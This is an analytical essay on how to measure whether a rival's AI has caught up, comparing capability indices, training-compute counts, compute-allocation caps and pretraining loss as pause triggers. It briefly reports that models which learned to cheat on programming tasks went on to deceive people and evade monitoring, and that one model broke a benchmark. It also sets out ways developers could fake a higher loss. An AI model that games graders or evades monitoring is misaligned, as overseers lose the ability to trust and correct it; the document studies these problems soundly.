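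Other organisations' indices don't even agree on the overall order of models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored that model at 61, level with OpenAI's previous model and five points below Fable 5.1. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 tasks, but found it weak at software engineering. They left out industries such as real estate to concentrate on fields where they expect frontier models to matter most. Choosing an index therefore means choosing which abilities count, and a rival's government could reasonably object to a choice that made the rival's models look more advanced.

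Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low overall scores despite being very capable in their field, so a secret project devoted to hacking could stay well below a general threshold. A rival may also be dangerous in one field before it matches the best models there. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity version of the index, while the best closed models scored 171. In a controlled test, it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

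Finally, Epoch can revise old scores. It fits all the data together, so new results for some models can slightly change the scores of others. In October, Mantell and Stewart gave scores of 169 for Astra and 166 for Fable 5.1, three and two points higher than in Jaeho Lee's analysis. New results for the two models, changes elsewhere in the data, or both could explain the increases. A trigger set at 168 would have gone from unmet to met without anyone releasing a better model. The November change in method then moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

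Small technical choices can also affect a capability index. Epoch's new statistical model doesn't allow a perfect score, so Epoch records 100% as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the formula places a model that scores 99.9% about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with about 22 points at 99%. The effect on the final score should be smaller, because that score also reflects other benchmarks. But *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objects that the choice still affects the index, and perfect scores are becoming more common.

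### Private tests, more benchmarks and fixed versions

Private test sets are the best protection against contamination, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Epoch's data include results from a private set of FrontierMath problems. But testing a closed model normally requires sending the questions to the developer's computers, where staff could keep a copy. Open-weight models are easier to test safely because testers can run them on their own machines. A private set doesn't prevent developers from tuning a model to a familiar style of problem, and it can't be used on a model that the rival refuses to let anyone test.

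Using many benchmarks makes tuning harder and limits the damage from any one bad test. Bad tests are common enough to matter. Epoch began publishing benchmark reviews in October 2026. In one batch, it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also reports that Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch's own benchmarks, which uses a board game. Such errors could determine whether a pause is triggered if the trigger used only one test, but would have less effect on an index of 41 benchmarks.

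A broad index also makes selective reporting less effective. Developers may publish only their best results, so Epoch runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, which report them whether good or bad. But a broad index averages out a model's strengths and weaknesses. A separate index for each dangerous field would fix that but rely on fewer tests. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores are based on only a few tests.

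Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof", which holds only while people keep making harder tests. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A leading model that scored 98% on every test would have no index score, so a trigger based on the rival's gap to the leader would have no gap to measure.

Parties could deal with revisions to an index by naming a fixed version. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* identifies its index as version 4.1.1 and lists the nine tests in it. Parties could freeze such a list along with the scoring software, so that nobody could move a rival across the threshold by adding a benchmark. Epoch has also planned to let users choose their own subset of its benchmarks, and Anthropic already calculates a version of Epoch's index partly from internal benchmarks. But a frozen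 list still saturates, though more slowly than a single test, and developers have longer to tune their models to it.

The alternative is to accept whatever the latest version shows. Manifold's prediction market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the most recent official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch has changed the method or the benchmarks. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person who settles the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. Bettors can tolerate that, but a government whose companies had to stop training would probably contest such an adjustment.

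Naming a reference model instead of a number would avoid some of this trouble. The pause could begin when a Chinese model ranks above GPT-6 Astra on the current index, whatever score Astra then has. Rankings seem more stable than scores. When Epoch refitted the index with extra data on older models, the largest move was five places, from 97th to 102nd. OpenAI would have to keep Astra available for testing so Epoch could run both models on each new benchmark.

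## Training compute as the measure

Unlike a benchmark score, training compute, measured in FLOP, can be determined without a finished model or a developer willing to let others test it. The developer can calculate the compute before training begins, and outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model or from the machines used to train it.

### Estimating a model's training compute

For pretraining, the usual approximation is

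training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation for them includes only those parameters.

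Developers of closed models rarely publish either number, so outsiders often estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

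Errors in these inputs multiply. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of frontier models from chip and cost data, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its models from that year took less than 10^26. Nesov concluded in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that these probably included several Opus 4 models. He then revised his assumptions about the chips' efficiency, the amount of training text and the number format. The format matters because chips process 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, so a FLOP limit is ambiguous unless its drafters specify the format.

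If Nesov is right about which models were below the line, his first guess was at least three times too high. The training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the leader would use only 1.6 to 2.9 times as much compute as a rival four to eight months behind on the same path, so an error as large as Nesov's could exceed the whole American lead.

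### Why lawmakers chose it

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, argues that compute is a useful measure because training an advanced model takes a lot of it, and because the count is objective, can be estimated by a developer in advance and can be checked by a regulator afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, because only runs that cost millions of dollars reach it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that few companies have enough computing power to matter, though it notes that export controls on chips make the subject politically contested. If inspectors could count the chips in a rival's data centre, they could work out the largest training run it could support, perhaps months before a model existed.

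Compute also tracks ability fairly well while the training method stays the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared training compute with the length of tasks that models in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families could complete. The relationship was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales and was the same in both families.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Office can raise or lower that threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP, and California combines it with a revenue threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, also used 10^26.

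California may change its training-compute threshold. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. In November 2026 the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers should fall to 10^25 operations.

These laws use compute to decide which developers must report, test and plan for accidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute only as a first filter that leads to closer scrutiny. If such a filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas the same mistake in a capability-parity trigger would halt an industry.

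### Why a rival can catch up on less compute

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates about 3.5-fold a year. At the faster rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 2.9 × 10^25 in a year and about 8 × 10^24 in two. A rival could then match today's frontier in late 2028 without crossing even the EU's threshold. A compute threshold could also trigger a pause unnecessarily, because a rival with poor algorithms could use 10^26 FLOP to train a mediocre model.

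Even with fixed algorithms, abilities may not grow smoothly as training compute increases. GPT-3 models could barely do arithmetic until their training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and think the underlying ability improves gradually. The distinction may not matter much for a trigger, because an attack on a computer network also tends to be all or nothing.

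The formula 6 × N × D leaves out reinforcement learning, where compute depends on the number and length of the model's attempts. This omission was minor when the main work after pretraining was fine-tuning on small datasets, but it is no longer minor.

A developer can also use more compute when the model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or running several copies at once. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in America, Europe, Britain and China largely assumed that more capable AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to this alternative. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* raises the same problem. A rival that answers each question with ten times the compute may close part of the gap without increasing its training compute.

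Distillation is probably the hardest case for a trigger aimed at China. It gives China some of the benefit of the leader's compute, which a count of China's own operations wouldn't include.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). At about the same time, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and a co-founder, posted on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models use. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many had used considerably less. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

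In March 2025, Willison (2025) reposted a note whose writer said Anthropic had told them that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Twenty-one months later, most of its new models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's conclusion that as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if nothing limited the speed of its research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

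Knowing the exact size of Anthropic's largest training run would tell an observer little about how fast its research was moving, because a large run can be a small share of its compute spending. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its compute spending has been growing fourfold annually. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or roughly 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

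But McCandlish wrote "most" and named no models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, the threshold still covers the models that matter most.

The disclosure also troubled people who want a treaty with compute caps. backslashN pointed out that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown, would make algorithmic discoveries public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, smaller clusters become dangerous and a secret project is easier to hide. Nesov replied that this depends on the abilities in question. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods discovered since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP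 to reproduce it.

### What a binding text would have to count

"Training compute" has no agreed definition. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, but the EU also counts compute used for other work meant to make the model more capable before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

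The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a broader rule in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*. He starts with what he calls the compute causal graph, which is every computation whose result could have changed the model's output. It includes training, data preparation and, if another AI model produced some of the data, that model's training. The graph ends where a human made a significant change to the input.

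A fine-tuned model's training compute includes the compute used to train the original model, generate the fine-tuning data, and do the fine-tuning. A distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the larger teacher model. If a developer trains several models and a person discards some of them, the discarded runs don't count.

A hypothetical rival does five pretraining runs of 2 × 10^25 FLOP each and keeps the model from one of them. It uses 10^25 FLOP to have an American model write synthetic data and another 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The American model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

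| Counting rule | Compute included | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run only | One run | 2 × 10^25 |
| All the rival's own work on the released model | Plus synthetic data and reinforcement learning | 4 × 10^25 |
| Aguirre's rule | Plus the American model's training | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Aguirre's rule with discarded runs included | Plus the other four runs | 1.9 × 10^26 |

The totals differ by a factor of more than nine, and a trigger set at 10^26 fires under two of the four rules.

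Aguirre designed his rule for a cap of 10^27 FLOP on everyone, with an international agency that could lower the cap as algorithms improved. Counting compute generously makes sense for such a cap, because a developer shouldn't escape it by distilling a huge model into a small one. But as a trigger for a pause, the rule would exaggerate how close a rival was. If a rival distilled from the leader's best model, the rule would add all of that model's compute to the rival's own, so the rival would appear at least level with the leader even if the distilled model was far weaker. Someone would also have to find out how much compute the leader had used and whether the rival had used the leader's model.

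The exemption for discarded runs depends on human judgement, which is becoming a problem as AI agents take over more research. If an agent chooses which of five runs to keep, all five may count, but perhaps only one does if a researcher approves the agent's choice with one click. An auditor would have trouble telling these cases apart even in a cooperative laboratory.

### Thresholds relative to the largest run

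A fixed compute threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. They forecast how many would pass each threshold by the end of 2028, and compared this with the number that would pass a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date.

| Threshold | Models captured, median forecast | 90% interval |
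|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 to 16 each year | 6 to 35 |

To get these figures, Kumar and Manning projected that the world's compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes by extending the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to the largest models. Anthropic's disclosure casts some doubt on that last step, since its total spending grew much faster than the size of its typical training run.

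The moving threshold suits a regulator because it keeps the workload steady. Applied to a rival, it becomes a gap trigger, which starts the pause when the rival's largest training run uses at least a tenth as much compute as the leader's. But if 14 to 16 models a year qualify, a serious rival would probably meet the condition almost all the time. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, a tenfold difference in compute equals about 22 months of algorithmic progress, far more than the American lead.

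A smaller factor, such as 1.5, would be closer to the lead, but outside estimates can easily be off by more than that. The leader's largest run may also be secret, in which case it could move the threshold without anyone outside the company knowing. Kumar and Manning forecast only released models.

### The share of compute spent on capabilities

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes tracking how a developer divides its compute instead of how much it uses in one training run. Each company would log everything that runs on its chips and convert the chip hours to a common unit, since one new chip may do the work of several old ones. It would then classify the work, publish the share of compute that goes to each category, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check the figures.

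In one example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and development, 19% on serving customers, 4% on screening for misuse and 4% on other research, and leaves 7% idle. Capabilities research and development includes testing algorithms, generating data, training stronger models and running existing models to help with any of these.

Larsen and Dean propose limiting that share to 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would add a year before the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI systems build their successors. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a more durable agreement.

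A simple model suggests why a cap might work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If labour stays fixed and the capabilities share of compute falls from 64% to 15%, progress slows to about 52% of its former pace. The slowdown should be larger in practice, because the AI systems that do much of the labour would also run on the capped compute. Tadepalli attributes more than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to causes other than AI assistance, mainly more research compute, and takes this as a reason to restrict that compute.

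The definition of capabilities work is the weak point. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss actual capabilities research. A company could also move experiments to rented machines outside the audit. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic version would not hold up against a company determined to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

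In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo) rate a cap on AI R&D compute as similar to or slightly better than a rule that delays the use of new models in AI research, though they would ideally combine the two. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures.

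All of this is designed for limits on a company's own research, and it couldn't show that a rival was close to the leader, because the share of compute a rival uses for capabilities measures its effort rather than its results. A rival could use 80% of its compute for capabilities and still be years behind, or use 10% and be level because it had stolen the leader's model. A share also leaves out how much compute a rival has in total. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China. If each country's frontier companies held all of its AI compute, American developers using 15% for capabilities would still have about twice the capabilities compute of Chinese developers using 64%.

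Audited totals of training compute could at least warn that a rival was speeding up. But the rival would have to open its logs before any pause began, and it would have little reason to do so unless the leader opened its own at the same time. The logs would be much more useful once both sides had agreed to stop, because an auditor could use them to check whether capabilities research had ended.

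## Pretraining loss as the measure

Pretraining loss measures the result of a training run, while compute logs record only the computation used. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss with less compute, so loss is an attractive way to judge a rival whose methods keep improving. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on loss. He meant limits that each developer would apply to its own models, and using loss to show how close a rival has come is in some ways harder.

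### From probabilities to a score

At each point in a test text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers call this quantity cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e^loss.

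In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model gives "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 20%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61. The loss is their average, 1.54. The perplexity is about 4.6, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" 40% would have a loss of 1.30 and a perplexity of 3.7.

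A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can give short codes to tokens to which it assigns high probability. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training such a compressor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only make use of it.

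Loss measures how much probability a model gives the correct token, which isn't quite the same as how often its top guess is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose model A gives the correct token a probability of 51% every time, so its top guess is always right and its loss is 0.67. Model B gives the correct token 95% four times out of five and 10% the fifth time, when it ranks another token higher. B has a lower loss, 0.50, even though its top guess is wrong a fifth of the time.

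### OpenAI's record and the proposed limits

OpenAI has tracked its loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5 it has measured loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki published the results on 22 November. He acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify that. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values.

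| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

The last two columns follow from the loss. The typical probability is a geometric mean, equal to one divided by the perplexity.

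*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that as the loss fell, OpenAI's models first became fluent in conversation, later reached expert level in cybersecurity and most recently solved open problems in mathematics. But no one could predict from the loss which ability would appear at which level. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, and says developers may not be testing for them today. Someone drafting a fixed-level trigger would therefore have to pick a loss without knowing what a rival at that loss could do.

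Pachocki also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse as loss falls, and models to become more aware of being tested. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he asks developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. After the first limit, developers would agree on further ones.

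He did not give a value for the first limit, and neither did Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, when they took up the idea in an essay on 30 November. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say who would check compliance or what the penalty for breaking a limit would be.

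OpenAI's leaders have proposed one of a trigger's terms, the measure M, but have not specified T or V. They have also proposed a condition for lifting the limit, which most descriptions of a parity trigger lack.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki admits. Scores are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to practical tests of what a model can do, and they leave out progress made after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. It is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable, such as a random password in a piece of code. A difference of 0.02 might matter far more close to the floor than it did at 0.90.

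### The sudden fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They excluded an unreleased internal model and fitted two joined lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would need about five months at the later pace to get from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's window, compared with about three years at the earlier pace.

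The amount of time that a given gap in loss represents has therefore changed very quickly. A gap of 0.02 represented about eleven months of OpenAI's progress before the change and less than seven weeks after it. An American lead of four to eight months would be a gap of 0.007 to 0.015 at the earlier pace and 0.05 to 0.10 at the later one. If governments had negotiated a gap trigger in 2025 from the earlier trend, it would have been badly out of date by the summer.

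Whether the new pace will last depends on what caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed this, and then made several larger runs in quick succession on computing power it already had. gw calls this the null hypothesis and doesn't claim to have proved it. Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, much of the fall was a one-off catch-up. AI systems could also have contributed by helping with OpenAI's research, and that effect would be more likely to continue.

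The way OpenAI measures loss may partly explain the apparent acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. Critics have also pointed out that OpenAI measures loss on code and that newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and the timing of gw's story gives some independent reason to think it is real.

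Capability indices show no matching break in 2026, which is puzzling if pretraining suddenly improved so much. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that the reason may be that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, while most benchmarks let a model write a long chain of reasoning, so a model can do well on them despite a mediocre loss. Pachocki notes that such reasoning doesn't lower the measured perplexity. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis and gave the note containing it less review than its usual reports.

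Loss also failed to reflect most capability gains over a long period. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, though OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. In late 2025, a lag trigger based on loss would have placed a rival with GPT-4's loss almost three years behind, even if the rival's finished model was as good as GPT-5.2.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from the first Claude to the company's latest internal models. He wants to limit development to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and wants to work on shared measures. But he raises three objections to basing a limit on loss.

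The most damaging objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the scores, and 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026) gives the losses.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
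| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index. If a point on that index is worth about the same as one on Epoch's, the gap equals about 17 months of progress at the frontier's pace after April 2024. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 at nearly constant loss.

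Loss can rank a less capable model above a more capable one. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. A parity trigger set at the same loss would have started a pause if a rival had GPT-4.5, but not if it had o3.

These are a few chosen models, so they don't show how much progress a loss measure usually misses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate that from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model (the model after pretraining) and fitted an equation that predicts the finished model's Epoch score from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace would have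 continued without any improvement in loss.

Ivanov concludes that capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress, provided the result carries over to closed models, which he considers far from certain. If pretraining were capped, developers would probably put more effort into everything else. The estimate also implies that a trigger set at a fixed loss would go out of date, because models at that loss become more capable by about seven index points a year. A rival that reached the threshold in 2028 would be about 14 points more capable than one that reached it in 2026.

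Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily game the measure. It could avoid a limit, giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as capable.

He also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A flaw in a grader can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and grading, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. 极客慢生活 also cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A parity trigger based on loss would create a similar incentive, because a rival could avoid setting it off by holding its pretraining at the same level and using its compute for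 reinforcement learning.

Kaplan would track three measures besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these could work alongside Amodei's proposed waiting period, and he raises the idea of evaluators inside the laboratories. Since Pachocki asked for perplexity "and other measurements", the two chief scientists disagree less than the headlines suggested. Of Kaplan's additions, only overall capability is much help in judging whether a rival has caught up. The ability to evade monitoring indicates how dangerous a model is, but a rival's model could have that ability and still be well behind.

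### Raising the loss on purpose

The argument about gaming the measure began within hours of Pachocki's essay. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that perplexity is very "Goodhartable", meaning it would stop being a good measure once developers had a reason to manipulate it. He thought it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that the perplexity of a pretrained model is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but agreed that a developer could easily do it by sabotaging the score on a particular dataset.

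Ivanov gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. If the model assigns zero probability to any token in the test, its loss is infinite, because the formula takes the logarithm of zero. The model could still be extremely capable.

A developer could also raise the loss in a way that is harder to notice. It could add one meaningless token to the vocabulary and make the model always give it a probability of 10%, scaling every other probability down to 90% of its former value. The loss would then rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, on any text. That equals about eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace, or almost five years at its earlier pace. The developer could block the token when customers use the model, which would restore the other probabilities and make the model behave exactly as before.

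An inspector with full access to the model would probably find this particular trick and could undo it with a line of code. Davidmanheim's point is stronger when a developer wants a *low* loss. Developers get a low loss by building a better predictor, unless they train on the test text, which is why researchers trust the measure inside their own companies. But a developer subject to a limit, or a rival that would rather not trigger a pause, wants a high loss, which is much easier to fake.

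Stein-Perlman had two further objections, which apply even if nobody cheats. A limit on pretraining loss does not restrict later training. It also lets a company keep discovering better algorithms during the pause, and if China stole them all at once, the pause would probably end suddenly. His first choice is caps on research compute, and his second is delays before developers may use new models. Davidmanheim agreed that a rule about pretraining alone is insufficient, and would start by stopping all training until developers have agreed on rules. Larsen and colleagues were less critical. They think refusing to train models with lower perplexity for at least a few months would be good, though worse than other ways of pacing, and could be part of a larger scheme.

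### Why two developers' losses can't be compared directly

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable, not their heights. The companies split text into tokens differently and test on different text.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. One tokenizer might treat "unbelievable" as a single token, and another might split it into "un", "believ" and "able". Once a model has seen "un" and "believ", the last piece is easy to guess. A tokenizer that makes smaller pieces spreads the same uncertainty over more predictions, so the average loss per token falls. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit.

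The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, usually the number of bytes in the text. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) also converts natural logarithms into bits:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes)

Take a test file of one million bytes and two invented developers.

| | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250,000 | 400,000 |
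| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Total loss | 200,000 | 224,000 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.323 |

The rival's model needs 12% more bits to encode the same file, so it is the worse predictor, even though its loss per token is much lower. That loss would have to fall to 0.50 per token for the rival to match the other model.

Small differences in tokenizers matter too. If a new tokenizer produced 5% more tokens and the model predicted the text equally well, a loss of 0.80 would fall to 0.76. A drop of that size would take OpenAI three months at its recent pace and more than a year and a half at its earlier one. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is concerned that its published graph may not correct for the change.

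OpenAI staff answered Davidmanheim's criticism by saying that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers isn't hard. They are right that the adjustment is easy, but it doesn't correct for differences in test data. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and some code has more of the repeated boilerplate that any model can predict. Even if both companies published bits per byte, no one could tell which model was better from a score of 0.28 on one codebase and 0.30 on the other.

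### A common test, and whether a rival would take it

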